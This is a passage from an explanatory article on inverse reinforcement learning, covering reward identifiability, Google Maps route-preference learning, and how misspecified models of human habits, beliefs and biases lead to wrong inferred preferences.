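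The result for fragments depends on two favourable assumptions, though. The observer can ask about any fragment, even a single step compared with nothing happening, and the person's errors follow the Boltzmann form exactly. The second assumption makes comparisons with errors more informative than comparisons without them, because someone who never erred would reveal only which option she preferred, not by how much.

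The other gap in the behaviour row, the division of reward among chance outcomes, explains why the two commuters looked alike at a 50% forecast. A day of cycling is worth 6 to the original commuter if the evening stays dry and −1 if it rains. For the other commuter, it is worth 3 if dry and 2 if wet. Both pairs average 2.5. So do −1 for a dry evening and 6 for a wet one, which would describe someone who prefers cycling in the rain.

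If the chance of rain is always 50%, a system that has learned the wrong pair of rewards will still serve the commuter well. If she moves to a town where the chance is 10%, a day of cycling is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−1) = 5.3 by her real preferences, far more than the bus at 2. By the rewards of the woman who loves rain, it is worth −0.3, so the system would send her to the bus. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. A reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply any expected reward for the actions whose transition probabilities change. The proof needs rewards that depend on the outcome, as they do for someone who minds getting wet. A reward that depended only on the state and the action could not be divided differently among the outcomes.

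Observing her in both towns solves the problem. If a day of cycling is worth x when the evening is dry and y when it is wet, the old town gives 0.5x + 0.5y = 2.5 and the new town gives 0.9x + 0.1y = 5.3. Only x = 6 and y = −1 satisfy both equations. Skalse and colleagues suggest this remedy and cite earlier work, by Amin and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues, that reduced the ambiguity by combining behaviour from several tasks.

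The large supply of behaviour helps here because it is varied, since people already commute in both wet and dry cities. A billion trips under the same forecast would not provide this advantage. The observer must also either follow the same people as they move or assume that commuters in different cities want the same things.

Skalse and colleagues don't address how much data it takes to get close to these limits. They also note that people are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

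### 110 million trips in Google Maps

The largest test of IRL on real behaviour comes from Google. Barnes and colleagues wanted to suggest routes that match what travellers prefer, including preferences about hills, scenery and safety that an estimate of travel time ignores. Their states are the 200 million road segments of the Google Maps network, and their actions are the turns between segments. The data are anonymised trips that users made over two weeks. After removing trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length, the researchers trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million from different dates. The average drive was 9.7 kilometres long and crossed about 100 road segments.

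Most IRL methods have to solve a planning problem every time they adjust the rewards, which is very slow on a map of the world. The researchers cut the map into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. They also merged segments that offer only one way on, which together with a related change to the graph made training 2.7 times faster. Their new algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, saves time by modelling the driver's uncertainty only for the next few turns:

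1. With the current rewards, a standard route-planning algorithm finds the best path to the destination from every road segment.
2. Starting from the values of those paths, the system works backwards through H rounds of the Boltzmann calculation. Each round scores a turn by its own reward plus the value of the place it leads to, and then combines the scores of all the turns available at a segment into a new value for that segment. This produces a probability for every turn.
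3. The predicted driver follows these probabilities for H turns and takes the best path from there on.
4. For each segment of a real trip, the system calculates the expected use of the roads ahead in two ways. In one, the predicted driver makes the next turn. In the other, the real driver's turn comes first and the predicted driver takes over afterwards.
5. The system raises the rewards of turns that are more common when the real driver goes first, lowers the rewards of those that are less common, and returns to step 1.

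Choosing H means choosing a model of how drivers behave. With H = 0, the predicted driver never leaves the best path. With H = 1, the algorithm becomes the action-by-action formula of Ramachandran and Amir, and with unlimited H it becomes the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues. H = 10 was the most accurate setting and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers may weigh all their options for the next stretch of road and only approximate the rest.

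The evidence for that idea is thin. In tests on nine cities, the new algorithm beat the next-best IRL method by 0.2 percentage points for both cars and two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters. The researchers call the gains statistically significant, but the p-values are 0.051 and 0.122, and neither meets the usual 5% standard. As with the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, learning preferences at all mattered much more than the choice of formula:

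| Test | Method | Exact route match | Overlap with the driver's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, worldwide | Fastest route | 0.389 | 0.654 |
| Driving, worldwide | Fastest route with hand-set penalties | 0.428 | 0.691 |
| Driving, worldwide | Receding horizon IRL | 0.496 | 0.721 |
| Two-wheelers, nine cities | Fastest route with hand-set penalties | 0.448 | 0.715 |
| Two-wheelers, nine cities | Receding horizon IRL | 0.556 | 0.759 |

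The hand-designed baseline penalises things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Barnes and colleagues report 15.9% more exact matches than this baseline for driving and 24.1% more for two-wheelers. These gains are relative, and for driving the gain is about 7 more trips in every 100. The overlap rose by only 3 percentage points, so many of the baseline's misses must have been near misses.

### What the large dataset paid for

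The researchers did not vary the number of trips, so they do not show how much worse the system would have been with one million. They did vary the size of the reward model, which gives indirect evidence. A simple weighted sum of road features, with 3,900 parameters for the whole world, matched 45.5% of drives in the nine cities. A neural network with 144,000 parameters matched 46.3%. Adding a separate parameter for every link in the road graph, 360 million in all, raised this to 50.3%. A few thousand trips could not determine 360 million parameters, so most of the improvement over the simple model depended on a very large record of trips.

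Some of those numbers have nothing to do with preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, and the system learned a large positive reward that cancelled out the error. In Spokane, it learned a large negative reward for a stretch that the map wrongly showed as drivable. These corrections are useful for navigation, but someone who read the rewards as a list of what people value would wrongly conclude that Nottingham drivers especially like the gated road. Tran and colleagues warn more generally that a flexible reward model can absorb measurement errors, unavailable options and congestion along with tastes.

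Training on a small area and using the result everywhere would have taken much less computation, but the regional models did worse outside the regions they were trained on. Barnes and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that local preferences matter. Whatever the cause, the rewards transferred more easily to new destinations than to new places. The team also decided against learning to choose among the five or so routes that Google Maps already offers. The driver's actual route was often not among them, so no amount of training would have let the model choose it.

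Other failures were mathematical. Two methods meant to solve the maximum-entropy equations faster did not help, because one was numerically unstable and the other was faster only on maps of up to about 10,000 segments. The maximum-entropy model also broke down when the penalty for driving got too close to zero. It gives some probability to every possible path, including those that go round in circles, and there are more long paths than short ones. If the penalty is too small, the long paths outweigh the sensible ones and the predicted driver never arrives. The team managed this with careful settings. Models with a finite H do not have the problem, because the predicted driver eventually takes the best path.

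### Matching drivers who were following the app

An exact match shows that the system predicted what a driver did, which Tran and colleagues insist is different from recovering what she prefers. The distinction matters here because all the trips come from people who had navigation switched on, so the app was giving them directions.

Such guidance can influence behaviour very strongly. *Customizable and Jointly Optimized Route Planning* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Alibaba's Chinese navigation service Amap, reports that over 95% of people using online navigation follow the top-ranked route. A system that treats those trips as the users' own choices learns largely from the previous system's suggestions, and its own suggestions then shape the next set of trips. Testing on later dates does not help, because the app was guiding those drivers too.

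A driver who accepts a suggested route reveals something about her preferences, since she could have turned off, but her choice doesn't show whether she liked the route best or never considered another. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) deals with a similar problem in learning whether travellers obey a route planner. When the recommended route is also the one a traveller would have taken by default, her trip does not show whether she meant to follow the advice.

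The trips on which drivers left the suggested route are more informative. If Google's users followed suggestions as often as Amap's, drivers left the route on about 5.5 million of the 110 million training trips. That is still a lot of data, although some of those drivers will have just missed a turn. The Google results do not separate these trips from the rest. The hand-designed baseline matched fewer than half of the trips, so drivers were not just following that baseline. But it used fixed estimates of travel time and could not react to the day's traffic, so the IRL system's extra matches could come from the drivers' preferences, from whatever the live app was recommending, or from both.

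Zhao and colleagues responded to the problem by writing preferences down instead of inferring them from trips. "Avoid congestion", for example, might mean the least congested route whose time and distance are at most 1.2 times the minimum. They use recorded trips only to predict facts about a route, such as how long it takes and how often drivers abandon it. This avoids the feedback loop but brings back the hand-written objectives that IRL was supposed to replace.

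Another team at Amap, with some of the same members, instead collected more trips than Google had used. In *Towards Full Candidate Interaction*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) released a dataset of 512 million route requests from 175 million users in 370 Chinese cities. Their system ranks a list of candidate routes and does no inverse planning, so it is not IRL. It treats the candidate closest to the path the user drove as better than each of the others, and gives less weight to trips that none of the candidates fits well. In effect, it turns each trip into a set of comparisons, using a formula much like Bradley and Terry's. In offline tests, the routes it picked covered 85.7% of users' actual paths, a looser standard than Google's exact match. In live use, it improved on the previous system by 1.2%. The labels still come from people whom Amap was guiding.

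Tran and colleagues, whose search for studies ran to August 2026, still give Google Maps as their example of inverse planning at this scale, and they note that routes selected by a platform may not reveal what the population prefers. They argue that testing whether a reward function is right requires either a change in the world or data from people whose rewards are already known, which in practice means simulated people. One version of Guo and colleagues' model scores travel time and tolls separately, so it predicts how many drivers would switch routes if a toll doubled. A real toll increase would test that prediction, but another hundred million ordinary trips would not. Tests against real changes like this were scarce among the transport studies that Tran and colleagues reviewed.

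## What happens when the model of the person is wrong?

So far the commuter has chosen by the Boltzmann formula, and her only mistakes have been random. Suppose she also has a habit. She took the bus for years before she owned a bicycle, and some mornings she walks to the bus stop without thinking. The habit doesn't reflect what she wants, but it adds 0.8 to her log-odds of taking the bus (the log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p))). On a dry morning with a 50% chance of rain later, a day of cycling is still better for her by 0.5.

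Her log-odds of cycling are now 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so she cycles on about 43% of these mornings instead of 62%. An observer whose model leaves out habits inverts the usual formula and estimates Δ at about −0.30. After 10,000 trips, his 95% confidence interval is −0.30 ± 0.04, so he is almost certain that she prefers the bus, even though she prefers cycling.

He would have been more likely to get the right answer with less data. After 10 trips, there is a 21% chance that she has cycled on more than half of them, which would give him the right answer by luck. That chance falls to about 5% after 100 trips and practically zero after 10,000. With 20 trips, his interval typically runs from −1.2 to 0.6, which includes the true value of 0.5, but with 100 trips it typically runs from −0.7 to 0.1, which excludes it.

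Statisticians divide the expected error of an estimate into two parts:

expected squared error ≈ b² + v/n

The *bias*, b, is the gap between the truth and the value the estimate settles on. The *variance*, v/n, comes from chance and shrinks as the number of records, n, grows. For the commuter's trips, b is −0.8 and v is about 4.1, so the squared error is 0.68 after 100 trips and 0.6404 after 10,000, and it never falls below 0.64.

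Now suppose that someone asks her 400 times which kind of day is better, and that habit doesn't influence her answers. Those answers would give an estimate of about 0.5, plus or minus 0.2, with a squared error of 0.011. By the same formula, about seven such answers would give as accurate an estimate as an unlimited number of trips, though the formula is only rough for so small a sample. The example assumes that the answers are unbiased, but real answers have errors of their own.

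### Where the estimate settles

The statistician Robert Berk proved a general result of this kind in 1966. As data accumulates, a Bayesian observer's beliefs concentrate on whichever of the allowed hypotheses comes closest to the true process. Halbert White, an econometrician, worked out the corresponding theory for maximum-likelihood estimates in 1982. "Closest" refers to the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which for a reward function R is:

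D(R) = Σ_a P(a) × ln(P(a) / P(a | R))

P(a) is how often the person takes action a, and P(a | R) is how often the model predicts she would take it if R were her reward. If the record covers many situations, the observer averages D over them. He ends up with the allowed reward that best predicts what she does, whether or not it is her actual reward.

The divergence also determines how fast he becomes confident. For the commuter, D is 0 at the wrong value, Δ = −0.3, and 0.079 at the true value, Δ = 0.5. On average, each trip multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong value by exp(0.079), or about 1.08. After 100 trips, the odds against the truth are typically 2,800 to one. A good prior would delay this, but could prevent it only by ruling out the wrong value.

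In this case, a Boltzmann model with no habit term and the wrong reward for a bus trip, 1.4 instead of 1, predicts exactly how often she cycles under every forecast. Testing the model on trips held back from the training data would therefore not reveal the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states more technically that the reward implied by a wrong behaviour model is still well defined but need not be the agent's own.

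The mistake shows up only when the habit no longer accompanies the preference. If the commuter moved house and lost the habit, the observer would expect her to cycle on 43% of such mornings, but she would cycle on 62%. Records from other people with the same habit don't help, because the errors are all in the same direction. If an equal number of people had a habit of cycling, the errors might cancel out in the city's average, but the estimates for individuals would still be wrong.

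### A closed café, a late paper and 99 dull days

An IRL system can make similar mistakes when it misjudges what people believe. In one example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone travels to a café without knowing that it has closed. A system that assumes people know everything relevant might conclude that he wanted a walk. Another person takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. She may believe that it works, she may have picked up the wrong pill, or she may want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. A third person keeps forgetting his passwords and resetting them. A system with no model of forgetting may infer that he wants to reset passwords, and the more often he forgets, the stronger the evidence for this looks.

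Their most detailed example is a simulation of a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task such as writing a paper. Working subtracts 1 from her utility, finishing adds a reward R, and each day of delay subtracts a tiny amount. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day if R were large enough and otherwise never do it, but Alice does it on the last day.

People often behave like this because of *hyperbolic discounting*, meaning that they give a cost tomorrow much less weight than the same cost today. If work tomorrow seems half as bad as work today, Alice will prefer to start tomorrow, and she will think the same the next morning. On the ninth day she can no longer put it off, so she works if she cares enough about the paper.

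Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian IRL on Alice's record with two behaviour models. The first allowed for random errors of unknown size but not for hyperbolic discounting. After Alice had waited six days, it gave high confidence that R was smaller than the cost of the work, meaning that she didn't care much about the paper. An assistant relying on that estimate might have stopped reminding her of the deadline. When she finished the paper, the estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started, because the model could fit the whole record only by treating her behaviour as very erratic. The second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never gave high confidence that she didn't care. It did better because Steinhardt and Evans knew which bias to include.

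The model that best predicts a person's behaviour may still be wrong about what she wants. Suppose that someone does dull work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys dull work predicts her actions correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes her goal could get all 100 right, but if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to the goal and mispredicts two days, it scores only 98%. The longer a plan takes, the less a model's accuracy improves by including its goal. But if a shortcut to the goal appeared, the model that assumes she enjoys the work would wrongly predict that she ignores it.

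Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that understanding her goal would also help to predict details, such as which dull tasks she chooses and how she does them. They reply that linguists similarly hoped that building the tree structure of sentences into language models would improve prediction. Those models were worse at predicting the next word than models that treated text as a plain sequence. This is an analogy, and they claim only that the same could plausibly happen in IRL.

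The smoker in their post, Bob, is a harder case. Bob would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or thinks he would relapse anyway. A model on which he values smoking therefore predicts his behaviour well across a wide range of situations, including imaginary ones. But he may not value it at all, and a helpful assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments. Unlike the commuter, whose house move would reveal the observer's mistake, Bob might never do anything that reveals it. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard IRL would not find people's true values even with unlimited data from randomly varied situations.

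### Options that the person never considered

An observer can also be wrong about the choice set, as he was on the mornings when the commuter's bicycle had a flat tyre. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy design catches her eye. She never notices the cheaper, plainer packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

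If the shopper picked something outside the choice set that the robot assumed, the mistake would be easy to detect. Freedman and colleagues studied mistakes that the person's choice doesn't reveal. They used four 20-by-20 grids containing lava, in which a simulated person picked the best path from her own choice set. A simulated robot then inferred from that single path how much she minded lava and each extra step. The researchers measured *regret*, the reward that the robot lost by assuming the wrong choice set. They ran 24 trials for each kind of mistake. In the table below, the "best option" is the best one in either the person's real choice set or the robot's version of it.

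| Options the robot assumes | Could the person take the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of her real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All her real options, plus others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of her real options, plus others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All her real options, plus others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of her real options, plus others | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, because the robot usually ended up with the same policy despite the mistake. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. In one example of this kind, both of the person's options were long paths through lava, and she took the slightly less bad one. The robot didn't know about the other path and assumed she had turned down shorter ones with less lava. It inferred that she wanted to travel as far as possible through as much lava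 as possible, the opposite of what she wanted.

The first two rows mirror each other exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that such mistakes cancel out on average if the person would choose the same option from either set and the robot is equally likely to have the larger or the smaller set. The mistakes don't cancel out when a robot makes the same one about every shopper.

They suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options, since this makes the disasters in the last row less likely. But this is also the mistake in the peanut example. In a further simulation, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot thought she had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava altogether. Its beliefs about her reward were badly wrong, with a regret of 0.67. It is better to find out what people noticed, which purchase records seldom contain.

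### Does a small mistake in the model cause a small error in the reward?

No behaviour model will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging and one encouraging result on this question.

The discouraging theorem covers continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any behaviour model, any finite record of actions and any limit on the model's error, however small, Hong and colleagues show how to construct a person whose reward the observer gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person's behaviour stays within the error limit, and the recorded actions are the ones they are most likely to take.

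Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1. She likes low numbers, but she is also overwhelmingly attracted to a tiny range just below 1. The range is so narrow that she rarely picks from it, so a model without this quirk describes her behaviour almost perfectly. But if an observer using that model sees only one number, and it comes from that range, he will conclude that she likes high numbers.

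Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks have to coincide exactly with the actions on record. A new record of the same person would mostly fall outside the sliver. The commuter's habit is worse in this respect, since it affects every new record in the same way.

Their encouraging theorem sets a limit on the error:

expected squared error of the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

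Here D is the divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts for her true reward, averaged over the situations she gets into, and c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best-fitting value. The theorem requires that exactly one reward fits the data best and that the model satisfies *strong log-concavity*. This roughly means that if raising some reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation problem can violate this condition. In their example, going up is the best move when a certain reward is low or high, but not when it is in between.

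The commuter meets both conditions if the observer considers only values of Δ between −0.5 and 0.5. D is 0.079 and c is about 0.17, so the squared error can be at most 0.94. The actual squared error, 0.64, is within that limit even though the observer's estimate has the wrong sign. The theorem guarantees that the limit falls as the model improves. With a habit of 0.3 instead of 0.8, for example, the estimate would settle at 0.2, which has the right sign. But the limit applies to the squared error, so D has to fall to a hundredth of its size for the limit on the error itself to fall to a tenth.

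Hong and colleagues also worked out limits on D for two biases: false beliefs about what actions lead to, and excessive focus on the near future. Both limits are proportional to the size of the bias, but the multipliers can be very large. For false beliefs, the multiplier includes 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This term is 2,500 in their grid experiments, where γ was 0.98, so the limit is too loose to be informative unless the person's beliefs are almost exactly right. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula.

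In those experiments, a simulated person had to choose between a nearby square worth 1 and a more distant goal worth 3, with lava in between and a 30% chance that each move would go astray. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal. The researchers made the person either underestimate the chance of going astray or care too little about the future, and gradually strengthened that bias. The error in the inferred value rose with D, but less than proportionally. They got similar results in the video game Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad from how a simulated pilot flew when the pilot misjudged the engines or was still learning.

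Hong and colleagues also had ten people play Lunar Lander. Many did not allow enough for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a clone on all the players' flights together and used it as the "true" human. As they mixed more of the clone into a model of a near-optimal pilot, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate, with no sign of a small model error causing a large reward error.

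This is good evidence that better models help when a single number is unknown. However, the mixing moved the model straight towards the right answer, which researchers trying to improve a model of real people don't know.

### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out exactly how far a person can depart from each standard behaviour model before the model gives the wrong reward. It assumes unlimited data and uses two standards of success. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one. The stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the best policy is not available. The paper also covers maximum causal entropy, a version of the maximum-entropy model for environments with chance outcomes.

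| Behaviour model | Departures that leave the optimal policies right | Departures that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the best actions remain the most probable and every action has some probability | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

The Boltzmann model is therefore fairly robust by the weaker standard. The observer will correctly tell the commuter to cycle as long as cycling is what she does most often, which is true for any habit below 0.5 but not for her habit of 0.8.

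A habit of 0.3 would pass this test but could still lead to a bad decision. The observer's estimate of 0.2 implies that the bus fare cut, worth 0.4 a day to her, would make the bus her better option. But her true Δ is 0.5, so cycling would still be better.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate initially presumed that small errors in these values would lead to only small errors in the resulting policies. A year later they examined that case and found no such guarantee.

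In the later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) criticised the squared difference that Hong and colleagues had used to measure how far apart two reward functions are, because two tiny rewards can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores scale and any changes that never affect the ranking. It is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated.

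By this measure, the inferred reward can be about as bad as an unrelated one, however small the error in the discount factor. Suppose the commuter gives the evening 99% of the weight of the morning, and another woman has the same rewards except that the ride to work is worth 99 less to her and the ride home 100 more. The two women behave identically, because −99 + 0.99 × 100 = 0. But an observer who thinks they give the evening 98% of the weight will calculate that the second woman's extra rewards come to −99 + 0.98 × 100 = −1, which is enough to reverse a preference of about 0.5 for cycling. Since both women produce the same record, he cannot be right about both of them. With larger rewards that cancel out in the same way, a much smaller error in the discount factor would have the same effect.

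Estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, as Skalse and Abate point out, so observers will often get this number slightly wrong. The same problem arises with transition probabilities, because two rewards, like those of the commuter and the woman who loves rain, can be indistinguishable at one chance of rain and imply opposite choices at another.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. A commuter with a Δ of 0.01 cycles on 50.25% of mornings, and one with a Δ of −0.01 on 49.75%. An observer who is wrong by half a percentage point may mistake one for the other, which by this measure is the largest possible error. Skalse and Abate prove that the problem remains even if every reward function has the same overall size. Someone with a large reward function can still be nearly indifferent, because the reward can consist almost entirely of potential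 shaping, which has no effect on behaviour.

### Why the two sets of results differ

The theorems start from different assumptions, so they don't contradict each other. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, whereas Skalse and Abate allow for many. The example with the two women depends on the second assumption. If the observer knew that no single ride could be worth close to 100, he could rule the second woman out. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but the observer would have to be sure he had not excluded the true reward. They also object that Hong and colleagues never show that strong log-concavity holds in typical cases.

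The two pairs of theorems also differ in what counts as failure. Hong and colleagues' encouraging result concerns the average error for one true reward, in situations the person actually encounters. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that covers every allowed reward, so a model fails if there is a single bad case, however unusual. Under their measure, a mistake about a nearly indifferent person also counts as total, although the commuter with a Δ of 0.01 would lose almost nothing by taking the bus.

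The optimistic assumptions are therefore most plausible for narrow tasks with a few unknown numbers, such as how much drivers dislike tolls and hills. They are much less plausible for human values in general or for a reward model with 360 million parameters, like the one in Google Maps, where many different rewards are likely to fit the data about equally well.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another optimistic result. It assumes that some reward close to the true one would fully explain the person's behaviour. Under this assumption, the inferred reward works in new environments about as well as the person does, apart from an error that shrinks with more data. This fits with Skalse and Abate's 2024 proof that the Boltzmann model tolerates exactly those departures that are equivalent to a small change in the reward.

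The commuter's habit is equivalent to adding 0.4 to her reward for each bus trip, which is enough to reverse her preference. To find the size of this change, the observer would need information about how she chooses from something other than her ordinary trips. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two approaches researchers have tried: adding knowledge about human behaviour to the model by hand, and learning the model from data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known.

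## Can the model of the person be learned from data too?

Behaviour data is so plentiful that researchers have hoped to learn from it how people make mistakes, as well as what they want. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on comparisons, considered the best possible case for this idea in a 2015 post, *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard*. He imagined a system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano called this the *easy goal inference problem* because it removes every practical difficulty, such as missing records and slow computers, but he thought it was still wide open.

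The commuter's table would cover every forecast and every fare, including mornings that will never happen. It would show that moving house would raise her cycling from 43% to 62% of dry mornings with a 50% forecast, but not which figure reflects her preferences. The move might break a habit of taking the bus. Or she might like cycling more in the new neighbourhood, in which case she made no mistakes in the old one.

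Christiano doubts that a better understanding of the brain would settle such questions. Human decisions come from a messy mixture of processes that evolved because they helped people to reproduce. Any principled answer to what the brain is optimising would probably be something like "reproductive success", which nobody wants an assistant to pursue for them. He also expects that describing all the ways people fall short of rationality would be about as hard as describing their behaviour completely.

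The usual methods of machine learning don't help either, because developers judge a model by how accurately it predicts. A perfectly accurate model of the commuter could only mimic her, including on the mornings when she walks to the bus stop without thinking. To do better than she does, a system needs information about which of her choices were mistakes, and the table doesn't contain it. Christiano accepts that a simple model of errors is good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but he doesn't expect it to work for designing a city or running a company.

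Bob, the smoker in Steinhardt and Evans's post, would keep smoking whether he values it or is only addicted to it, so both theories predict his behaviour equally well. People choose between these theories using their experience of addiction and their sense of what others care about. Steinhardt and Evans doubt that anyone could easily turn this understanding into a formal assumption, or into a test of how well a theory predicts behaviour in imaginary situations.

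### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a theorem about this problem in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*. They describe a person as a pair, (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her *planner*, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and biases, so it is the same thing as the true behaviour model. A pair fits her behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the policy she follows.

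Suppose that the commuter has no bus habit and never makes a random error. On a dry morning when the chance of rain in the evening is q, a day of cycling is worth 6 − 7q to her and a day of bus trips is worth 2. She therefore cycles whenever q is below 4/7, or about 57%. At least three pairs fit this behaviour:

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What a helpful assistant would do when rain is unlikely |
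|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Dry ride 3, wet ride −4, bus trip 1 | Takes the option with the highest total | Help her to cycle |
| Anti-rational | Dry ride −3, wet ride 4, bus trip −1 | Takes the option with the lowest total | Send her to the bus |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Cycles if the chance of rain is below 57%, whatever the rewards are | Nothing |

With a 20% chance of rain, cycling is worth 4.6 to the rational commuter and the bus is worth 2, so she cycles. To the anti-rational commuter, cycling is worth −4.6 and the bus is worth −2, and she also cycles, because she always picks the option she likes least. An assistant that acted on the anti-rational explanation would put her on the bus in good weather and on her bicycle in bad.

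No experiment could distinguish the rational commuter from the anti-rational one. If a tram line opened, the reward for a tram trip would have opposite signs in the two explanations, but both would predict the same choice. The indifferent commuter needs a habit for every situation, and a complete list of those habits is Christiano's table.

Observing her under more forecasts or in more cities does not reduce this ambiguity, unlike the ambiguity that remains when the behaviour model is right. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces her actual behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier result on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make the assistant's loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

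### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Many theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. No observation rules out the theory that the sun will go out tomorrow, but the theory that it will rise as usual is simpler. An anti-rational commuter also seems far-fetched, so one might expect a preference for simplicity to exclude her.

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the published version of the paper, argue that it would not. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The argument has four steps:

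1. Any pair that fits a person's behaviour can generate that behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
2. The indifferent pair consists of that shortest program plus a few lines stating that the reward is always zero. It is therefore close to the minimum length.
3. To turn the rational pair into the anti-rational one, a programmer only has to add two minus signs. The two are therefore about equally complex.
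4. A realistic pair also has to specify where and by how much a real person's choices fall short of what she wants. This takes extra information, so its program is probably longer than the indifferent pair's.

The extra information in step 4 could be considerable. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner would need to include how strongly such irrelevant numbers influence her, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

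The commuter's bus habit is a small example of the same problem. The true explanation uses two numbers, one for the bus trip and one for the habit, but a single value of 1.4 for the bus trip fits her ordinary choices just as well. An observer who prefers simple explanations will choose the single number.

Steps 1 to 3 hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations take little code. Someone could design a language in which the realistic pair was the shortest program, but it would be a strange one. Step 4 is a conjecture, which Mindermann and Armstrong support with mostly qualitative arguments because they have no formal definition of a realistic pair. They point out that such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

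The theorem also allows behaviour to be informative. Behaviour rules out most combinations of planner and reward, even though it can't rule out any reward by itself. If we assume the commuter is close to rational, her choices reveal a good deal about how much she minds rain. The theorem concerns an observer who makes no assumptions of this kind, but most people make them about their friends.

### Assumptions that break the tie

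Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add *normative assumptions*, which favour one pair over another that produces exactly the same behaviour. These assumptions therefore can't come from observing the behaviour. They give the example of someone at a spelling bee who gets a letter wrong, swears, calls himself an idiot and looks down at his feet. Without further assumptions, these are just more actions to explain. But an observer who assumes that people show shame when they fail at something they wanted to do can infer that he was trying to spell the word correctly.

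With such an assumption, simplicity becomes useful again, because it is simpler to suppose that shame means roughly the same thing each time than to interpret every blush separately. A few assumptions might then cover many cases. The system must still treat shame as evidence rather than as something to minimise, or it might try to stop people from attempting anything difficult.

A weak assumption is enough to exclude the absurd explanations. If people usually do better by their own standards than they would by acting at random, the commuter is neither anti-rational nor indifferent. But that assumption doesn't exclude the explanation that a bus trip is worth 1.4 to her, because under that explanation her choices are perfectly sensible. To tell whether she likes the bus or takes it out of habit, the observer needs a more specific assumption, such as that a groan at the bus stop on a sunny morning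 is a sign of a mistake.

People constantly make judgments like this about each other, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong take this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. But they also list ways in which these judgments vary. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and even the order of questions can change how someone assesses her own values. People are likely to agree about the commuter who forgot that she had a bicycle, but less likely to agree about Bob, since some regard smoking as a choice that others should respect.

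### Writing particular biases into the model

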